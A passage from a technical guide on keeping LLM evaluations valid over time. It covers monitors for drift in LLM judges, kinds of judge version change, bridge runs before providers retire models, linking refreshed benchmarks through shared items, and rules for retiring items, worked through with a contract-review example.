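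The direction of the other change depended on whether the judge could read the papers. On 22 papers, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 17 points higher than Opus 4.6's when both rated the same critiques without the papers, but 14 points lower when both could also read them. To save money, the contract team might send the July judge only the May judge's written explanations, without the contracts. That could make a stricter judge look more lenient, or the reverse. Re-scoring has to use exactly the input that the judge received the first time.

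Guo also found a large interaction between the critiques and the model rating them. With the papers in view, replacing the earlier critiques with the later ones lowered the accept share by 50 points when Opus 4.6 was the rater, but by only 23 points when Opus 5.5 was. A team that used only one of these raters would have reached a very different estimate of the critiques' effect than a team that used the other.

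### Anchors that the pipeline can't affect

The two-by-two table helps after a score has fallen, but an anchor set can provide a warning earlier. Its outputs and human grades are fixed, so changes to the pipeline can't affect it. If the judge's grades on the anchors shift by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, builds a monitor on this principle:

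1. Before monitoring starts, people grade the anchors and the judge grades them too. The average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones is the baseline.
2. As new outputs arrive for grading, the judge also re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth output.
3. The monitor adds each result to its running evidence that the judge has become stricter or more lenient, and raises a judge alarm when that evidence crosses a threshold.
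4. A separate monitor watches for a fall in the pipeline's scores. If it raises an alarm, the team waits for a set number of further outputs before blaming the pipeline.
5. If the judge alarm has already sounded, or sounds during the wait, the verdict is that the judge has changed. Otherwise the verdict is that the pipeline has changed.

The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the pipeline's scores. Either alarm may sound first.

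The evidence in step 3 works like a bet. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of \$1 and bets on each re-scored anchor that the judge has become stricter. Li converts the gap to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1}{2}$$

The stake is then multiplied by $1 + \lambda(g_0 - g)$, where $g_0$ is the baseline and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results.

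The contract team could use the 200 outputs on which it tested its judge. In May the judge wrongly failed 9 of them and wrongly passed 4, so $g_0$ is 0.4875. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the stake changes as follows:

| Judge's verdict on the anchor | $g$ | Stake multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly fails it | 0 | 1.49 |
| Agrees with the lawyers | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Wrongly passes it | 1 | 0.49 |

If the judge hasn't changed since May, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the bet makes no money on average. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville limits the chance that such a stake ever reaches \$20 to at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. Adding a second bet, that the judge has become more lenient, brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%. If the judge has become as strict as in the example, the average multiplier is 1.025, and the stake typically reaches \$20 after about 220 re-scored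 anchors.

If the team already suspects the judge, it can re-score all 200 anchors at once. The stricter judge would pass 162 of the 180 correct outputs and fail 17 of the 20 wrong ones. Correcting July's 83% with those new error rates gives 90.7% again. The correction is rough because the anchors include only 20 wrong outputs.

### How many anchors are enough

Li tested the monitor by replaying stored grades for about 1,500 AI-written answers with human ratings, and again for a similar number of summaries. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and the change came after the 300th. One change, which Li calls a silent version bump, was a deliberate swap of the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It raised average scores by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another was an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores. These are the results for the AI-written answers,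 with 60 runs in each row:

| Change to the judge | Anchors | Re-scored after every | Blamed the judge | Blamed the pipeline | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different Gemini model | 200 | 5 outputs | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Different Gemini model | 50 | 20 outputs | 4 | 0 | 56 |
| Artificial drop | 200 | 5 outputs | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial drop | 50 | 20 outputs | 12 | 48 | 0 |

The 48 wrong verdicts are the most worrying result because they would have led a team to start repairing a healthy pipeline. The pipeline monitor received many more of the altered judge's grades than the anchor monitor did, so its alarm went off about 300 outputs earlier. A team that monitors its pipeline closely therefore also needs to re-score anchors often.

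The perfect record on the Gemini swap is less impressive than it looks, because the new model was more lenient and the pipeline monitor reacts only to falling scores, so the swap would not trigger it. Detection also took a median of 498 outputs after the change. On the summaries, the same swap was detected in 50 of 60 runs.

For a harder test, Li kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs, the pipeline got worse too. The monitor wrongly flagged the pipeline in 29 runs when it waited for 50 outputs, and in 10 when it waited for 300. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, the longer wait removed all the errors. Waiting longer is the easiest of the adjustments because it takes only time.

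When both alarms go off close together, Li's rule always attributes them to a change in the judge. A real decline in the pipeline's outputs can therefore go unreported until the team re-scores them with a judge it trusts. Pooling all the anchors also makes it harder to detect a change in the judge that affects only one kind of item, such as amended contracts.

Human grades can become outdated too. Suppose the company's lawyers decide in June that "reasonable notice" means 60 days instead of 30, and the team updates the judge's instructions. The new judge's grades will differ from the old human grades because it is correctly applying the current rule. Li recommends re-grading the anchors periodically. The team should also add some of the pipeline's recent outputs each time, because anchors from May can't show how a judge handles a style of answer that the system adopted in July.

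### False alarms from repeated testing

Li tried running an ordinary significance test on the anchors every time a new grade arrived, using a z-test at the 5% level on a moving window of recent grades. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on AI-written answers and 67% of those on summaries. The betting method did so in 3% of both.

The 5% risk applies to a single test. If a team runs $k$ independent tests on a judge that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

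$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 40% for 10 tests and 75% for 27. Li's tests overlapped, so they weren't independent, but there were up to 240 of them in each run.

A stricter threshold can prevent false alarms but miss real changes. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a standard change-detection method from the 1950s, after tuning it on runs without any change. On the AI-written answers, it kept false alarms to 8% but caught the Gemini swap only 8% of the time.

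The contract team could avoid the issue by choosing its test dates in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With four tests a year, each would need a p-value below 0.0125. The betting method is more useful for a judge that grades outputs every day, because the team can check the evidence at any time.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Once a team knows that the judge has changed, it has to decide what to do with the scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, argue that the remedy depends on the kind of change. They describe a judge's score for an item $x$ as

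$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, $w$ is the weight it gives each criterion, $b$ is its general leniency, and $g$ turns the result into a score. A new version can change any of these. To invent an example, suppose the old judge gave memos A, B and C scores of 8, 6 and 4:

| Kind of change | New scores for A, B and C | Remedy |
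|---|---|---|
| Moved origin ($b$ changes) | 7, 5, 3 | Estimate the shift on anchors and adjust the scores |
| Changed order ($w$ changes) | 6, 8, 4 | Re-score everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Lost resolution ($g$ flattens) | 7, 7, 7 | Don't use the new judge |

If the new judge ranks outputs differently from the old one, adjusting the old scores can't reproduce the new ranking. Two memos that both scored 6 under the old judge may get a 5 and an 8 from the new one, but a formula would convert both 6s to the same score.

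Zhang and Yang tested three replacements of open-weight models, so they could be sure that nothing except the judge had changed. The judges scored proposals for machine-learning research that human reviewers had already assessed. The shifts below are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores:

| Replacement | Average score | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Main kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
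| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD higher | 37% | Moved origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD lower, within chance | 39% | Changed order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD higher | 59% | Lost resolution |

Part of the turnover in the top 30% of proposals is noise. When the same version of Qwen scored the proposals twice, about a quarter of its top 30% changed. Switching versions added only about 12 percentage points to that turnover, compared with 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

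The Gemma result shows that an average can hide changes in a judge. The new version was much stricter on weak proposals (by 0.80 SD) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43 SD). These shifts nearly cancelled out in the average, so subtracting the average shift would have corrected almost nothing.

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each one, and its lists of defects separated good proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did, so it had failed only in turning its assessments into scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same model's scores didn't bunch together in this way when Zhang and Yang had it review computer code. A team that reads a few of a judge's explanations and finds them sensible could easily miss a failure like this, but counting how often each score occurs would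 reveal it immediately.

These results show that newer judges are not always harsher, contrary to common belief. In a later test of two commercial pairs, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one. Sunkavalli's essay judges also shifted in both directions, even within one model family. In Guo's peer reviews, however, six of the eleven version changes lowered the accept share by 25 points or more, and none raised it by more than 12. Newer judges may often be harsher on some tasks, so a team should measure the direction of the change on its own task.

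### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge before it grades anything that matters. Their anchor set has 48 items: 12 known to be good, 12 known to be flawed and 24 ordinary ones. Having the old and new judges grade every item twice takes 192 calls. The audit then asks three questions in order:

1. Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half the scores are identical, or the good items score less than 0.30 SD above the flawed ones, the team should not use the judge.
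2. Has the order changed? If the two judges' rankings agree less with each other than each judge's rankings agree with its own repeat, the team should re-score everything or keep the old judge.
3. Has the origin moved? If the judges disagree about which side of the pass mark an item falls on for more than 10% of items, the team should adjust the scores.

The answer to the second question was yes for all four replacements with published repeat runs on the anchors, including the Qwen and GPT pairs, for which Zhang and Yang still suggest adjusting the scores. The right remedy therefore also depends on how the scores are used. An adjustment can keep a pass mark roughly where it was, but it can't preserve a ranking. When Zhang and Yang adjusted GPT-5.4's scores to match GPT-5.5's, disagreement about which proposals passed fell from 33% to 19%, but the adjustment didn't change which proposals were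 in the top 30%.

Guo's reviews show how much a shift in the origin of a judge's rating scale can matter on its own. The two Opus versions agreed on 32 of 56 papers by their raw ratings, no better than chance. When each version accepted the 30% of papers it ranked highest, they agreed on about 46.

Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing the results for the open-weight models, so only the two commercial pairs test them independently. The anchors were also a poor guide to the size of a change. Gemma's shift looked larger on them than it was, and the GPT pair's disagreement about passing was 12.5%, compared with 33% on the larger set. If an audit result is close to a threshold, the team should check a larger sample.

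The contract judge gives only a pass or a fail, so the three kinds of change look different. A stricter judge fails more of both the correct and the wrong outputs, which lowers its sensitivity and raises its specificity, as in the example at the start. If both rates fall, the judge has become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If it passes nearly everything, it has lost its resolution. The team can correct the overall pass rate for a stricter judge, but without scores it can't tell which individual verdicts to reverse. The memos earn points, so the team can adjust each score.

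### Upgrades that don't improve the judging

A team should validate a newer version of a judge before assuming that it judges better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used four sets of human judgements to test four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. None of the nine MiniMax upgrades made a detectable difference, and the largest change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The tests could have missed gains of that size, so the result doesn't prove that the upgrades were useless.

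An upgraded judge can also make new mistakes even when its average accuracy improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested upgrades to a model that judged whether a passage answered a search query, keeping the prompts fixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade more often than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly. In the contract audit, such changes would appear as newly failing contracts.

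The effect of an upgrade can also depend on the prompt. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with people from 56% to 36% when the prompt asked for a grade directly. With a prompt that had the model grade each passage against a list of questions, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39% to 45%. A prompt tuned for one version may work poorly with the next, so Yu and colleagues advise validating the prompt again after every upgrade.

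### Changed prompts and unreadable verdicts

A team's own edits can change the judge even when the model stays the same. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, one judge scored the same eight stored outputs with three versions of its prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the original prompt, 8 with the next version and 10 with the last. The judge marked all eight outputs as breaking the required format under the original prompt, and none under the later versions. Eight outputs are too few to estimate how common such jumps are, but they show that a single formatting rule can determine the entire score.

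Edits that aren't meant to change anything usually have smaller effects. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. It also showed every judge each wording twice, to subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, at about three times the loss on the next most sensitive task. So the contract team's points for memos are probably more vulnerable to rewording than its pass-or-fail verdicts.

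A majority vote over repeated calls doesn't remove the problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of answers 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts, and switching prompts reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A prompt edit therefore needs a new version number and a fresh run on the anchors, just as a new model does. The team also shouldn't average scores from different prompt versions.

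Sometimes the software has misread the replies, even though the model's judgement and the prompt haven't changed. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. When the code couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate came from that default. Before spending anything on re-scoring, the contract team can compare the stored judge prompts from May and July to check for edits, and count the unreadable verdicts in each month to check for misread replies.

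## Deciding what to keep, re-run or retire after a change

Suppose the contract team's checks rule out the judge and show that July's lower score came from the contract system's model. The team had been calling the model through an alias, which the provider switched to a newer version in June. The old version is still available under a dated name. The team now has to decide what to do with its May results, some of which staff still rely on.

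### Which conclusions survive

For each conclusion that people still use, the team can ask four questions in order:

1. *Does it depend on the model?* The answer key is as right or wrong about the 400 contracts as it was in May, so the team keeps it.
2. *Is it a statement about the past?* "The system passed 88% in May" is still true. The team keeps it and adds the model version.
3. *Can the stored outputs settle it?* If a lawyer has since corrected 12 reference answers, the team can re-score May's outputs to find what the old version would have scored on the corrected key.
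4. *Can the team still run what it needs?* Whether staff can act on the system's terms without a lawyer depends on the system they use now, so the team needs a new run. Whether the old version gave in to users who suggested a wrong notice period depends on the old version. If nobody tested this in May and the provider has withdrawn that version, the team can't recover the answer.

A decision can still hold after the score behind it goes stale. July's 83% pass rate has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so a true rate below 79% is unlikely. If the company required 75%, staff can keep using the system while the team investigates. If it required 85%, lawyers should go back to checking the terms.

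A comparison goes stale when either system changes. If the team chose its system over a rival product in May, re-running only its own system in July would compare its new results with the rival's May results, even though the rival may also have changed.

### The bridge run

In a bridge run, the old and new model versions answer the same items while the provider still serves both. This separates the effect of the new model from other possible changes since May, such as changes to the search tool or the judge. If the old version now scores 87% and the new one 83%, the model accounts for about four points of the five-point drop since May, and the remaining point comes from something else or from chance.

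The team should alternate requests between the two versions, so that an outage or a slow hour affects both. It should run each version at least twice to measure ordinary variation, and hide from the judge and the lawyers which version produced each output. Collecting more outputs than the lawyers can grade now also makes sense, since they can grade the rest later.

If the provider withdraws the old version first, the team can still use today's judge to grade the outputs it stored in May and compare them with the new version's, contract by contract. But it can't run the old version on new items, with a new prompt or with a repaired tool. If it didn't store the outputs, it has only the score of 88%, from the judge and answer key it used at the time.

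### How much notice providers give

The provider's notice period sets the time available for a bridge run. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*. Google promises at least two weeks for previews but sets no minimum for stable models, which its list of models says "usually don't change". On its cloud platform, as of May 2026, Google announced a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version. It blocked new access one month before retirement, so an outside auditor who arrives late has less time than existing customers.

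Recent retirements show how the terms work in practice. The Gemini dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's notices.

| Model | Notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 months, to 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 3 months, to 14 January 2027 | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days, to 30 November 2026 | They fail |
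| Gemini 2.5 Pro (developer API) | 29 days, to 1 December 2026 | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 days, to 15 December 2026 | They go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

Argon had been generally available for seven weeks when Google announced its replacement. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got half the notice that OpenAI promises for generally available models.

Google's redirects can invalidate a bridge run. After 1 December, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` go to `gemini-3.8-flash`, so a team comparing the two would be comparing 3.8 Flash with itself and might conclude that the upgrade was harmless. To rule this out, the team has to check the version reported in each response.

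A model can also last longer on one platform than on another. A user of Google's developer forum pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that the developer API listed no shutdown date for that model, while the cloud platform listed 20 October 2026. According to its Firebase documentation, Google has since shut down its general-use 2.5 models on the cloud platform. Amazon also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock. A team that has missed a deadline should look for the old version on another platform, although that platform may serve it differently.

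The new version may also reject the old settings. Anthropic has refused requests that set the temperature since its API version of 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated the same setting in July. A team that ran its baseline at a temperature of zero should run the old version both at zero and with default settings, if the provider still allows it. The difference between those runs shows the effect of the setting, and the run with defaults is the fairer comparison with the new version.

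Evaluation tools can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its hosted tools for running and grading evaluations, and its service for storing reusable prompts, to close on 30 November 2026. A team should keep its own copies of its prompts, outputs and grades.

### Checking the judge on the new outputs

A judge's error rates depend on the outputs it grades, so they can change even if the judge doesn't. In the May validation, the judge caught 16 of 20 wrong outputs, a specificity of 0.80. Suppose 15 of those outputs gave the wrong notice period, and the judge caught 14 of them, while the other five missed an amendment, and it caught two.

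If the new version mostly gets simple notice periods right, a larger share of its errors will be missed amendments. With the proportions reversed, so that five of every 20 wrong outputs have the wrong period and 15 miss an amendment, the same judge would catch

$$5 \times \frac{14}{15} + 15 \times \frac{2}{5} \approx 10.7$$

of the 20, a specificity of 0.53. Correcting July's 83% with May's error rates gives a true pass rate of 84.0%. With the new specificity and the same sensitivity, it is

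$$\frac{0.83 + 0.53 - 1}{0.95 + 0.53 - 1} \approx 0.75$$

or 75%. The old error rates would have hidden more than half of the fall from May's 90.7%.

Style can affect sensitivity in the same way. A judge that looks for a clause number in the first sentence may fail correct answers from a model that puts its citations at the end. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge was much worse at grading the better of two models, which shows that such differences can reverse a comparison.

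Lawyers should therefore grade a fresh sample of outputs from both versions, shuffled together. As in May, the sample needs extra wrong outputs and the results need reweighting. Until the lawyers finish, the team can report the judge's raw scores but shouldn't correct the new version's score with the old error rates.

### Old prompts and new models

The contract system's prompt may contain months of fixes for problems in the old version's output. If the old version wrote long introductions, someone may have added "give only the notice period". A new version that follows instructions more literally might leave out the clause number and fail. Testing it with the old prompt would understate what it can do.

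To separate the prompt from the model, the team can run both versions with both prompts. These results are invented:

| | Old prompt | Re-tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 87% | 86% |
| New version | 83% | 89% |

The like-for-like result, which uses the old prompt for both versions, is a fall of four points. Staff experience this drop if the provider switches the model and the team does nothing. The re-tuned result, which compares each version using the prompt that suits it, is a gain of two points, from 87% to 89%, and is more useful for deciding whether to adopt the new version. The report should give both results and the number of prompts the team tried.

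The team should develop the new prompt on other contracts and run it only once on the 400 benchmark contracts. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1 point, trying ten equally good prompts on the benchmark and keeping the best would add about 1.5 points to the winning score by luck alone. The old version should also get a similar amount of tuning, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in tuning.

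A team can't always re-run a benchmark with the same settings after a model change. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, customers moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash have to replace a numerical reasoning budget with a choice of levels. The team then has to either use the nearest level and disclose that choice, or report results at several levels.

### Linking scores through shared items

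The team will also need to replace some of its contracts over time, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. If both versions of the model are available, the team can run both on the new items. Otherwise, it can link the scores using the items that appear in both versions of the benchmark. Testing organisations compare exams from different years in the same way.

In this invented example, the team keeps 260 contracts and replaces 140, and the provider has already withdrawn the old version:

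| | 260 shared contracts | 140 new contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 229 passes (88.1%) | Not run |
| New version | 221 passes (85.0%) | 105 passes (75.0%) |

The new version scores 326 out of 400, or 81.5%, on the refreshed benchmark. The old version scored 88% on the original, but the 6.5-point difference is misleading because the new contracts seem harder.

A simple link assumes that the gap between the two versions is the same on both groups of contracts when expressed in log odds, the logarithm of passes divided by fails. On the shared contracts, the gap is

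$$\ln\frac{229}{31} - \ln\frac{221}{39} \approx 2.00 - 1.73 = 0.27$$

Adding this to the new version's log odds on the new contracts gives an estimate for the old version:

$$\ln\frac{105}{35} + 0.27 \approx 1.10 + 0.27 = 1.37$$

Log odds of 1.37 correspond to a pass rate of about 80%, or 112 of the 140. The old version would therefore have scored about 341 out of 400, or 85%, on the refreshed benchmark. The estimated fall is about 3.7 points.

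The choice of shared items can change this estimate a lot. Suppose 20 of the shared contracts have amendments, and the old version passed 15 of them while the new one passed seven. Each version passed 214 of the other 240, so there is no gap on those. A link based on those 240 alone would estimate the old version's pass rate on the new contracts at 75% instead of 80%. The shared items should therefore have the same mix of contract types and difficulty as the whole benchmark, and the team should choose them before seeing the results.

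Uncertainty in the shared results also carries over to the estimate. If 20 shared contracts went from pass to fail and 12 went the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain. If the shared contracts leaked into the new version's training data, the new version will do unusually well on them, and the link will underestimate the old version.

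### Items that expire, stop discriminating or leak

Some reference answers expire because the facts change. On 18 September 2026 Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated", but by 2 November it had deprecated two of them. An item asking whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was deprecated would have needed a new answer within seven weeks. Anthropic has also updated its January 2025 notice about Claude Sonnet 3 to recommend Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't exist when the notice was published.

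The contract team can include a date in the question, as in "What is the last day for giving notice, as of 1 May 2026?", and freeze the documents the system reads. If the system can search live files, it may still find a later amendment. Each reference answer should therefore have a review date, and once that date passes, the team should exclude the item from scoring until a lawyer has updated it.

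Items that every system passes can still reveal a new failure, and removing them changes the scale. If 250 of the 400 contracts passed in every run, dropping them would cut May's score from 88% (352 of 400) to 68% (102 of 150), although the system is the same. The team can move most of them to a separate set that it runs after each update and expects the system to pass in full. A lawyer should first check a sample, because every system can also pass an item when the judge is lenient or when the systems share an error with the answer key.

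The team can use the altered copies of contracts to test for leaked items. If the system answers a copy with the original notice period, it may have memorized the original. A system that does much better on old contracts than on new ones of similar difficulty may also have been trained on the old ones. The team should report leaked items separately and replace them, since it can't undo the leak.

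### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many disciplines, went from very hard to mostly solved in under two years. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in the benchmark's January 2025 paper. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so the 66-point rise can't be credited to the model alone.

As scores rise, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of the recorded failures, so the failures that remain at 74.2% are weaker evidence of what the model can't do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the benchmark, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. A smaller, cleaner set can be better for comparing strong models, but its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier scores on the full exam. Anyone who kept an old model's answers to the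 full exam can link the two versions by re-scoring its answers to any questions that HLE-Diamond retains unchanged, without running the model again. A 1,000-question test is still large enough for most comparisons, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points at a score of 74%.

### Private and rotating items

Keeping items private makes leaks and deliberate tuning less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Outside researchers found many of the faults in public benchmarks only because they could read the items. A company auditing its own contracts has little choice but to keep its items private, since the contracts are confidential. A public benchmark that vendors use in their marketing needs more outside scrutiny.

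Private items aren't entirely secret either. The contract system's provider receives every contract, and the judge's provider receives the reference answers too. The team should check whether either company is allowed to store this data or train on it.

Rotation limits the damage from a leak but weakens comparisons over time. If the team keeps a random 65% of its items at each audit, the share of the original items that remains after four refreshes is

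$$0.65^4 \approx 0.18$$

or about 71 of the 400. Comparing the fifth audit with the first then depends on those 71, or on a chain of four links whose errors build up. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, the chain has one of $2\sqrt{4} = 4$ points. A fixed core of 260 items, with only the other 140 rotating, avoids this, but the core is then exposed for longer.

For the contract team, a fixed core of items plus a rotating group is probably the better choice. A growing gap between scores on the two groups would be a sign of leaks or of a change in the contracts. Builders of a public benchmark can publish each group of items and answers when they retire it, so outsiders can check old scores. They can also publish a hash of the private answer key beforehand, to prove later that they didn't change the key after seeing the results.

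### Version numbers and retirement rules

A version number should show which scores are comparable. The team could number its benchmark in three parts, such as 2.1.0:

| Part that changes | Example | What the team does with old scores |
|---|---|---|
| First (2.1.0 to 3.0.0) | Replaces items or changes the task | Links them through shared items or a bridge run |
| Second (2.1.0 to 2.2.0) | Corrects the key, the rubric or the judge's prompt | Re-scores the stored outputs |
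| Third (2.1.0 to 2.1.1) | Fixes a note that can't affect a verdict | Keeps them |

Every published score should include this number, the model and judge versions, and the run date. If a correction to an item changes what the system reads, the first part of the number has to change.

The team should also set its retirement rules before it sees another score, since it will otherwise be tempted to drop whatever hurts the current system. These rules would suit the contract audit, though another team might choose different limits:

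- Retire an item if its answer has expired and no date can fix it, if it has leaked, or if it is unreadable. Never retire one because the system fails it.
- Mark a result as unconfirmed when a monitor raises an alarm or the provider announces a change. Retire it as evidence about the current system if nobody has repeated it within 30 days.
- Retire a judge when its provider withdraws it or when it fails validation on the current outputs.
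- Retire the whole benchmark for a particular decision when its margin is wider than the difference that matters, or when lawyers find that more than half of a sample of recorded failures are faults in the benchmark. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after a similar finding.

Someone other than the system's developers should approve each retirement and record the reason. The team should then archive the retired items with their answer keys, outputs and grades, because it may need them to settle a later dispute about May's 88% result.
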